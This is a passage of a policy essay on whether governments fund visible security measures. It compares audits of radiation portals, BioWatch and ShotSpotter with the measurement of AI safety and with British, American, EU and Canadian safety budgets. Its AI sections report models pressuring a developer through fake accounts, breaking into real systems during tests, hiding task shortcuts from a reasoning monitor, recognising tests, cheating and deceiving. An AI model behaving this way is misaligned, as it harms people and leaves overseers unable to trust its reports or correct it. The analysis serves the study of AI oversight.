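The auditors learned much more about how the equipment performed than about why officials wanted it. The best evidence that visibility mattered for the portals comes from GAO's 2010 testimony to Congress, also titled *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*. GAO objected that the detection office had shifted its attention from gaps it had identified elsewhere to replacing equipment at established ports of entry, which already had radiation detectors. Visibility could explain that choice, since new machines at a busy port are easy to show to a visiting legislator. But false alarms at ports also held up trade, and shippers benefit from faster inspections whether or not they catch a smuggler.

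Three years after the inspector general's report, Chicago's aldermen voted to keep ShotSpotter. They may have wanted to be seen doing something about gun violence, or believed that the alerts saved lives. Residents could see that the city had a contract, but they could not easily check the equipment, since the company does not tell even the New York police exactly where its sensors are.

Urgency seems a better explanation for BioWatch. The government installed the samplers within two years of the anthrax attacks, when another attack might have come while it waited for a better system. Buying an imperfect system may have been reasonable in 2003, but it is harder to justify running it for another ten years without finding out what it could detect.

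Lobbying could push money toward equipment even if neither officials nor voters cared about visibility. Companies that sell detectors have good reason to court officials and answer critics, while nobody makes a comparable profit from detective work. These audits did not cover the companies' contacts with officials, so they cannot show how much lobbying mattered.

Weak tests and honest error explain much of the portal program. Officials who trusted the 2007 tests had grounds to think that the portals worked. The department's own review of the program later drew 32 lessons. One was that managers should not believe in a program so strongly that they ignore early signs of trouble, which suggests that officials believed in the portals and did not want them only for display.

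### Which programs get audited

Auditors tend to examine programs already suspected of problems. Members of Congress asked GAO to review the portals after years of concern about their cost and performance. New York's auditors began with July 2022 because the company's score was lowest that month, and they said their results were "not projectable" to other months. Yet July 2022 had the highest share of confirmed shootings of any month they examined.

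This kind of selection could make visible measures look worse than hidden ones even if they are equally good. Suppose a government runs 100 visible programs and 100 hidden ones, and ten of each fail. People complain about what they can see, so auditors find five of the visible failures but only one of the hidden ones. Anyone reading the published audits would conclude that visible programs fail five times as often. GAO can examine secret programs, but the public may never see the results. To remove this bias, researchers would need to choose programs at random, including successful and secret ones, rather than collect more audits of failed equipment.

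Audits can also become a form of display. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check the records and control systems around it. Organizations learn to produce what auditors can check, and the audit then reassures the public whether or not the work has improved.

The aftermath of the portal program partly fits his argument. GAO's 2013 report made four recommendations, all about reviewing canceled programs and sharing the lessons. GAO closed all four as implemented after the department issued a single written procedure in November 2014. The procedure formally required such reviews, but it did not show whether the department was buying better equipment.

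New York's police accepted two of the auditors' five recommendations, rejected one and took no position on the other two. They agreed to pay their bills within 30 days and to keep holding the company to the 90 percent target, which the auditors considered misleading. The comptroller, an elected official, also had a public audience, and his office's press release, *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), counts three rejections, although the audit records only one.

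Power's criticism does not fit all of GAO's work on the portals. GAO's auditors looked closely at how testers had calibrated the machines, and in the next round of tests the detection office kept the manufacturers' staff from helping run them.

### What stopped bad purchases

According to GAO's performance reports from the early 2020s, agencies carried out about three quarters of its recommendations within four years. That rate poorly measures what audits achieve, because it counts a new manual the same as a canceled program. It can also miss advice that agencies reject but later follow in substance, as happened with BioWatch's third generation and with SPOT, TSA's behavior detection program.

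In these cases, the stage a purchase had reached seems to have mattered more than whether officials accepted the auditors' advice.

| Purchase | Position when auditors objected | What the buyer did |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation portals | Full-scale purchase not yet approved | Canceled in 2011 |
| BioWatch, third generation | $5.7 billion of $5.8 billion unspent | Canceled in 2014 |
| BioWatch, older samplers | In use for more than ten years | Kept |
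| ShotSpotter in New York | In use since 2015, with $45 million paid | Renewed in 2025 |
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | In use, contract already extended | Dropped in 2024 after a mayor's veto |

Five purchases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has plausible explanations. If an attack or a shooting follows the removal of a running system, somebody has to take the blame. Canceling a system before it is installed takes away nothing the public can see.

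Congress's condition on the portals worked partly because it withheld money. GAO had already recommended a proper comparison of costs and benefits in 2006, but the detection office went ahead with testing without completing one. The office could not ignore a ban on spending. The border agency that would have to use the portals also took charge of the field tests, and its officers had little reason to overlook faults that stopped traffic or kept a machine from switching on.

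The numerical target also helped. If the standard had been only a "significant increase", officials could have presented a 70 percent cut in second inspections as a success. Because the department had committed to 80 percent before the tests, it had to report a failure. But the department chose its own targets. It set a demanding one for delays and an easy one for detecting shielded uranium, so a more reliable portal might have been certified and still missed uranium shielded by a competent smuggler.

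Funders can attach similar conditions to renewals. New York's auditors published their findings almost six months before the ShotSpotter contract ended, and the police said an evaluation before renewal was not feasible. If the 2021 contract had made renewal depend on an independent evaluation and a limit on false alerts, the police would have had three years to arrange the evaluation.

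## How well the effects of AI safety measures can be measured

New York's auditors could compare each ShotSpotter alert with what officers found at the scene. People who test AI models rarely have a record like that. The worst harms they want to prevent have not happened, so they measure things that should be related to harm, such as how often a model completes a dangerous task in a test or how many jailbreaks get past its filters.

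*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with scores, and finds common technical and conceptual shortcomings. It recommends that developers map what can and cannot be measured.

### What a good result shows

| Measure | A good result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
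| Evaluation | The model fails at dangerous tasks | These testers could not get it to do them | Whether more skilled testers could |
| Red-teaming | Testers find few ways to cause harm | Easy attacks are probably rare | What attackers with more time would find |
| Safeguards against misuse | Most harmful requests fail | Misuse takes more effort | How many people give up, and how many use another model |
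| Alignment training | Misbehavior in tests becomes rarer | The model behaves better in situations like the tests | How it behaves elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Few alerts | The monitor noticed little | How much it missed |

Most evaluations for dangerous uses measure what a model can do. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, points out that they don't measure what a model would do if it had dangerous tools alongside safe ones. Its PropensityBench puts models under pressure in simulated situations and records how often they choose the harmful option.

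Finding a danger reduces it only if somebody acts on the finding. Suppose a test has an 80 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, the developer fixes half of the flaws it learns about, and a fix removes half of the expected harm. The test then reduces the expected harm from that flaw by 20 percent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). A test with a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw would raise this to 22.5 percent. If the developer kept the original test but fixed every flaw it learned about, the reduction would be 40 percent. TSA had the same problem with its undercover tests, which kept finding weaknesses that the agency had set no milestones for fixing.

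A red team that finds nothing provides some evidence of safety, and statistics can be used to estimate how much. If testers try 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use and none produces a harmful answer, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. (The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of trials.) That would still allow up to 3,000 harmful answers per million requests. The calculation also does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose their requests at random.

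More testing does not fully solve this. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare testing a language model with testing ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row has more than a billion paths, and the number of possible inputs to a language model is far larger.

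Testers can measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, but it is harder to estimate how much harm the safeguard prevents. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives its red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses, because real attackers may work much harder than testers do. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's account of its safety strategy, acknowledges that red-teaming measures how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research. If a new filter raises the time needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to forty hours, the benefit depends on how many attackers would give up and whether they can get the same help from a model that anyone can download and retrain. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100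 training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training.

Alignment training adds the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If *m* is the rate of misbehavior in real use and *a* is the share of tests in which the model recognizes the test and behaves well for that reason, then:

misbehavior rate in tests = *m* × (1 − *a*)

A fall in the test score from 10 to 2 percent could mean that *m* fell to 2 percent while the model recognized no tests, or equally that *m* stayed at 10 percent while *a* rose from 0 to 80 percent.

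In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test.

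Monitoring can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, but it could find only incidents that leave signs of internet access.

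The incidents also show that testing can cause harm. The models ran without their usual safeguards and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to read it for signs of trouble. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run that made this monitoring less reliable. The run included a penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts, which means earning credit for a task without doing it as intended, for instance by editing a test so that faulty code passes. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

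In this kind of training, the developer scores a model's work and adjusts the model to make high-scoring work more likely. The penalty lowered the score whenever the model's reasoning discussed a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty either by doing the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and training could reinforce both.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who judged the run only by reading the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement.

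A fall in open discussion does not reveal how many shortcuts the model took in all. Suppose that the two percentages are shares of all its shortcuts, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of those the model discusses and 10 percent of those it does not. The catch rates are invented. For every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the figures would be:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
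| Openly discussed | 88.8 | 34.6 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 19.8 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 54.4 |
| Missed by the monitor | 19.0 | 21.3 |

On these assumptions, the model takes barely half as many shortcuts, but the monitor misses slightly more of them. If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks in the run, unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled and the monitor would miss far more.

Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Shah and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that using a monitor's judgments in training could lead a model to hide bad behavior instead of dropping it. Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* discusses a rule proposed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should train a model only on its final output and never on the methods they use to inspect how it got there.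 The rule seems hard to follow in practice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the problems in Anthropic's training, that the models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure.

New York's ShotSpotter target had a similar weakness, since the company could raise its score by sending more false alerts. But these didn't damage the city's other records, and auditors could still check the alerts against confirmed shootings. In Google's case, the penalty damaged the monitor's source of information.

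One accidental training run at one company cannot show how large the effect usually is, but a funder should still be careful about rewarding a developer for a better-looking indicator. Google must have had some way to identify the unmentioned shortcuts in the work itself, since it counted them. A funder could ask a developer for the results of a similar check, and ask it not to use that check in training.

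### Low risk and effective safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It claimed that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that undetected severe misalignment affecting all of their behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did attempt something catastrophic. One limitation the company lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

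METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

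Low remaining risk benefits the public, but it is not evidence that the safety budget achieved much, because a model may be too weak to cause much harm even without safeguards. Suppose a weak model would cause 1 unit of expected harm without safeguards and 0.9 with them, while a stronger model would cause 50 units without safeguards and 5 with them. The weak model is safer, but its safeguards prevent only 0.1 units of harm, compared with 45 for the stronger model's safeguards. Safety that depends on limited capabilities also disappears as models become more capable.

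The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions during its review. Because of examples that appeared only in the internal version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the public version would have had too favorable an impression of the monitoring.

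METR had much more access in November, when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

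Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

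*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make such limits clear to readers. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

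### How far experts agree about research

A funder who cannot measure the results of hidden work might ask experts which projects look best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well this works for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. A model had written the proposals, using questions drawn from real proposals.

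Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues found that, before the discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Baig and colleagues found that agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments made after discussion in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met that standard. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent afterwards. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different views on whether a technique would work.

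For their final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other experts would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. Because these are the clearest cases, two reviewers asked by a foundation to compare an ordinary pair would agree closer to 53 percent of the time.

A simple model shows what such low agreement means for a funder. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

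agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53 percent implies that each expert picks the better proposal about 62 percent of the time. A majority vote of nine such experts would pick it about 78 percent of the time, so a foundation could improve its choices by asking more experts. But 53 percent is so close to chance that the experts might have no skill on typical pairs. Experts who share a mistaken assumption would also agree without being right, and TASTE cannot detect this because nobody carried out the proposed research.

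The experiment may underestimate what good reviewers can do. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the schedule in the paper. Foundations usually take longer and can question the applicants. All the proposals came from one model, so they may have differed less in quality than a typical set of applications.

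So far, AI models do no better as judges. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched the experts' choices on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it.

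### Whether measurable problems get fixed first

AI models are far more useful for safety research when somebody can score the outcome. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents also sometimes tried to cheat (2.4 percent, according to the headline of Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures*, 2026).

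The agents could try many methods because they could measure whether each one had worked. Someone trying to predict how a future model might deceive its developers has no such measurement. UK AISI says that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on some important tasks and that new methods are needed to reveal these systems' failures.

If AI makes research on measurable failures much cheaper but not other research, money and attention will probably move toward the measurable failures. That may be sensible, since a funder who can fix ten real problems cheaply should usually do so, even if harder problems remain. It becomes a mistake if the fixes occupy people who could have worked on a more dangerous problem, or if executives conclude from the falling scores that a model is safe. The experiment does not show that either has happened. Chen and colleagues chose well-understood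 failures to find out whether agents could fix them, so their choice is not evidence of how companies divide their budgets.

Some useful safety work has no direct measure of its effect. Shah and colleagues describe interpretability, estimates of a model's uncertainty and safer design patterns as ways to strengthen other defenses. A researcher who improves an interpretability tool might make a monitor more accurate, but the gain would appear in the monitor's results. Unless somebody tests the monitor with and without the tool, a funder cannot tell how much the researcher's work contributed.

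Google DeepMind's choices also show that a preference for testable methods can have causes other than visibility. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they mostly favor methods that developers can quickly apply to existing systems and test as they go. They say some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

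### Whether red-teaming is security theater

Spelda and Stritecky make the most direct accusation that AI companies use safety testing for show. They argue that people accept companies' safety claims more because of the routines around testing than because of what the tests can establish. Governments want guarantees that companies cannot give, so companies go through cycles of alignment training and red-teaming and announce ambitious research programs to deal with the remaining problems.

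Spelda and Stritecky base their case on the limits of training with human ratings and of red-teaming. The people who rate a model's answers during training make mistakes and disagree, and the model may generalize wrongly from their ratings. Red teams then find some of the remaining gaps and the developer trains the model again, but attackers still find new jailbreaks. Spelda and Stritecky add that red-teaming is not well defined, so a company can use the term for almost any attempt to provoke harmful answers.

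All this shows that red-teaming cannot guarantee safety, but not that it is theater, since a measure can reduce risk without eliminating it, as seat belts do. Even Spelda and Stritecky note some evidence that filters trained on artificial examples make jailbreaks harder. Their criticism is strongest when a company presents a completed test as proof that a model is safe.

The best reply is that testing has led developers to change their products. OpenAI (2025) reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

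Anthropic also changed its practices after the UK institute reported Claude Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company had disclosed three incidents of its own only five days before the institute's report, so it is hard to say how much the institute's test contributed to the changes. It had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, but publishing them was not enough to prevent the incidents.

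The clearest case of a test changing a decision is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. A company that tested only for show would have had little reason to shelve a model because of the results.

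Nobody can say how much harm that decision prevented, because the model never reached the public. But the decision shows that the test could produce a failing result and that the company was willing to accept the consequences. A funder could seek both kinds of evidence without knowing the total risk, for example by asking a developer what result would have delayed its last release and how often testers' findings had led to a change.

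Public accounts of AI testing, including these cases, probably make it look better than it is. Companies and institutes readily announce flaws that have been fixed, but a flaw that testers missed stays unknown until it causes harm, and one that a developer ignored may stay confidential. Published audits of government equipment may have the opposite bias and make the equipment look worse than it is.

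Funders could learn more about how many flaws testers miss by paying two red teams to examine the same model without sharing notes. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but in practice the most obscure flaws would escape both teams, so the true number is probably higher than 30.

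## What governments fund through AI safety institutes and security programs

A government worried about AI can pay people to test the models, and it can also strengthen hospitals, power companies and disease surveillance against threats the models make possible. Britain announced money for both in October 2026.

### Britain's £415 million

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security programs:

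- £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million for other disease surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards.
- £70 million for a center that will use AI tools to find security flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
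- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents in the country's cyber defenses. It includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security firms.

The security programs add up to £415 million, about two thirds of the £621 million itemized in the UK plan, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Much of the rest is ordinary industrial policy, such as £60 million for a state fund that invests in British AI companies.

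The institute receives less than a third of the security money. Most of the rest goes to defenses that do not depend on which AI model an attacker uses. This is an advantage over testing, because a test that leads OpenAI to improve a safeguard does not change a model that someone has already downloaded. Disease surveillance would also help against natural epidemics, so it could be worth its cost even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen.

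OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. Both companies are American, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the same announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The credits may be a good bargain, but their face value is a poor measure of what they cost the companies or how much the laboratory will benefit.

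The laboratory could avoid the main weakness of BioWatch, whose air samplers ran for years before officials knew how small a release they could detect. For disease surveillance, the comparable figure is how many days sooner a system would detect an outbreak. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days sooner means a quarter as many people are infected when the response begins. If the laboratory estimated this lead time before buying equipment, the Treasury could use the estimate to judge its work.

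### The AI Security Institute before and after its change of name

The British government set up a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

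The institute continued its research on misalignment under its new name, although few voters would have missed that work. Its 2025 research agenda covers the loss of human control over AI systems as well as misuse, and includes work on alignment and on ways to contain a model that might be misaligned. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with partners including the Canadian government's institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

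The fund is a clear example of a government paying for work that produces little it can show voters, but the fund is small. The biosecurity laboratory alone will receive more than six times as much.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American center's $10 million a year is about one eighth of the British institute's budget. That puts the British budget at around $80 million, or roughly £60 million. HM Treasury gives the additional £120 million as a single sum. Spending it over four years would raise the institute's annual budget by about half, and spending it over two would double it.

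### The American center's $10 million

The US government tests AI models through a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The center began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

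Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more money, puts total funding for NIST's AI research and measurement at $55 million. TSA reassigned $196 million, nearly 20 times the center's annual budget, when it closed its behavior detection program.

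Four figures have circulated for the center, and only one of them is money it has received.

| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress provided for fiscal 2026 |
| $28 million | What the president requested for fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million | What a House bill would authorize for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $100 million | What the bill's sponsor proposed in an amendment, then withdrew |

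An authorization permits spending, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 and put off deciding how much to authorize. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's duties but admitted that nobody could yet say what the right amount was, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

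Babin's explanation is at least as plausible as the cynical one, which is that the committee voted to write the center into law because the vote cost nothing and showed support for AI safety. Legislators often settle an office's powers before its budget, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million.

At a hearing in July, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. He said the incident showed how urgent the center's work was. He had offered his $100 million amendment a month earlier, so the incident cannot explain his original proposal. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the center could use more money, mostly because the experts it needs can earn far more at private companies.

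The president's request gives different reasons for the increase. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers that raising funding from $11 million, by their count, to $28 million would speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors. The center would test commercial systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and study Chinese models, but the list does not mention misalignment.

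The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about $115 million, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, while giving the center $17 million more. It also protects quantum science, biotechnology and other favored fields, and nothing in it suggests that the center's gain caused the other losses. These figures therefore don't establish that money is moving toward a more prominent kind of safety work.

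Congress was still negotiating in early December 2026 and had not settled any of this. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft spending bills, which cover NIST, appeared on November 12. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Stand Up for Science Foundation).

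Three years of flat funding are hard to explain by a simple preference for visible measures. Testing AI models is popular in polls and easy to describe, so a Congress that wanted to impress voters could have paid for much more of it. The neglect is closer to what Mani and Mukand's model predicts when results are nearly impossible to judge. A simpler explanation is that the administration has mostly left the industry to regulate itself.

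### When the center stopped publishing

The American center has also become harder to check. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News reports that the center has no permanent leader, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials.

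The lack of published results from the American government's tests of AI models is evidence against the idea that visibility drives its spending, at least if "visible" means that the public can see the results. A government that tested models mainly for show would publish them. Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else attempting the same work. But critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, and outsiders cannot tell whether results are being withheld for security or to protect companies.

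ABC News compares the center's work with government crash tests, whose results officials publish and use to set standards for cars. Crash tests probably improve safety partly because the results are public, since buyers can avoid a car that did badly and manufacturers know it. A secret test of an AI model can reduce harm only if it leads the developer to fix the problem or the government to act.

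Some people in Washington think the new arrangement could help the center, because an office closer to the president might become more prominent and so get more money. If they are right, the center would become more visible to the people who set its budget but less visible to everyone else, which would not reassure the distrustful voter in Bueno de Mesquita's model.

### The EU and Canada

The EU AI Office's spending on safety is hard to isolate because the office is a department of the European Commission, but one tender gives an idea of the scale. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the office assess risks from the most capable models, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The office needs this help to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on those models, so the demand for the tests seems to come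 more from the law than from a wish to be seen acting on safety.

Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than the American center started with, though Canada's economy is far smaller.

### Sorting the budget lines

A known budget isn't enough to make a program visible, as the air marshals example showed. A stricter test is whether people can see the program's main output, meaning whatever is supposed to reduce harm. For a center that looks for security flaws, the main output is the flaws it finds and gets fixed, not its building or staff.

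In the next table, a program is "visible" if outsiders can confirm its main output without secret information or expert knowledge. It is "partly visible" if they can confirm some of its products but not the main one, and "hidden" if they can confirm little beyond its existence. Evidence of effect is "measured" if someone has compared harm with and without the program, and "indirect" if the program has led someone to change an AI system or how they run it. The last column gives the explanation for the funding, other than visibility, that best fits the program's stated purpose and timing.

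| Budget line | What outsiders can check | Evidence of effect | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK biosecurity laboratory, £100 million | Partly visible: published research, but not how early it would notice an attack | None yet | What a state does best, since few companies can profit from watching for outbreaks |
| UK disease surveillance and countermeasures, £65 million | Partly visible: approved drugs and vaccines, but not the quality of surveillance | None yet | What a state does best |
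| UK AI Security Institute, £120 million extra | Partly visible: published tests and standards, but not confidential ones | Indirect: Anthropic changed its practices after an institute report | Recent incidents |
| UK Cyber Shield, £60 million | Partly visible: which firms win grants, but not which attacks fail | None yet | Industrial policy |
| UK vulnerability center, £70 million | Hidden, unless it publishes how many flaws get fixed | None yet | National security |
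| UK-led Alignment Project, about £15 million | Partly visible: grants and papers, but not whether they make models safer | No direct measure | What a state does best, since basic research benefits everyone |
| US center, $10 million a year | Hidden since it stopped publishing | Indirect: OpenAI fixed two flaws the center found | National security and competition with China |
| EU contracts for risk assessment, about €9 million | Partly visible: who won the contracts, but not how good the tests are | No direct measure | A legal duty to enforce the AI Act |

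None of the eight lines is fully visible under this rule, though all would be under the looser one. None has a measured effect. Because the choice of definition determines whether the spending counts as visible, there is good reason to distrust confident claims that governments buy AI safety for show.

The indirect evidence is also weaker than it looks in a table. Anthropic might have changed its practices even without the British institute's report. Evidence of this kind can exist only for organizations that have been running for some time. The new British programs have barely started, so the lack of such evidence does not show that they have failed to reduce harm.

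The rival explanations are guesses about motives, and most of these programs probably have several. HM Treasury says the security package will protect the country, give investors confidence to build in Britain and encourage businesses to adopt AI. These reasons may be sincere. But a minister who chose a program because it would look good would be unlikely to say so. That no official mentions visibility is therefore not evidence that it played no part.

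### What announcements leave out

Because governments choose what to announce, a table built from press releases and budget documents will overrepresent the programs officials want to publicize and may miss most of the hidden work. Intelligence agencies almost certainly study AI threats, for example, but none of these figures include that spending.

Some of the missing work is only partly secret. In August 2026, the White House was developing safety measures with AI companies behind closed doors while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration also finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models that month but did not release it. Neither effort has a published cost, so a comparison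 of visible and hidden spending in the United States would have to leave both out.

Governments do not always spend what they announce. Britain announced its programs on October 24, ahead of the Budget, and the American figures for 2027 are still proposals. The American radiation portals cost roughly a tenth of what officials had planned because the program ended early. If the biosecurity laboratory opens late or the Cyber Shield shrinks, the proportions in Britain's package will change, and few people may notice.

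The budgets also don't show what governments would have funded if nobody had been watching. The best evidence would be officials' rankings of the options before ministers chose among them. If the Treasury had rejected a highly ranked but low-profile proposal in favor of the Cyber Shield, that would be better evidence of visibility's influence than any list of what it funded.

### AI cyber defense and ordinary precautions

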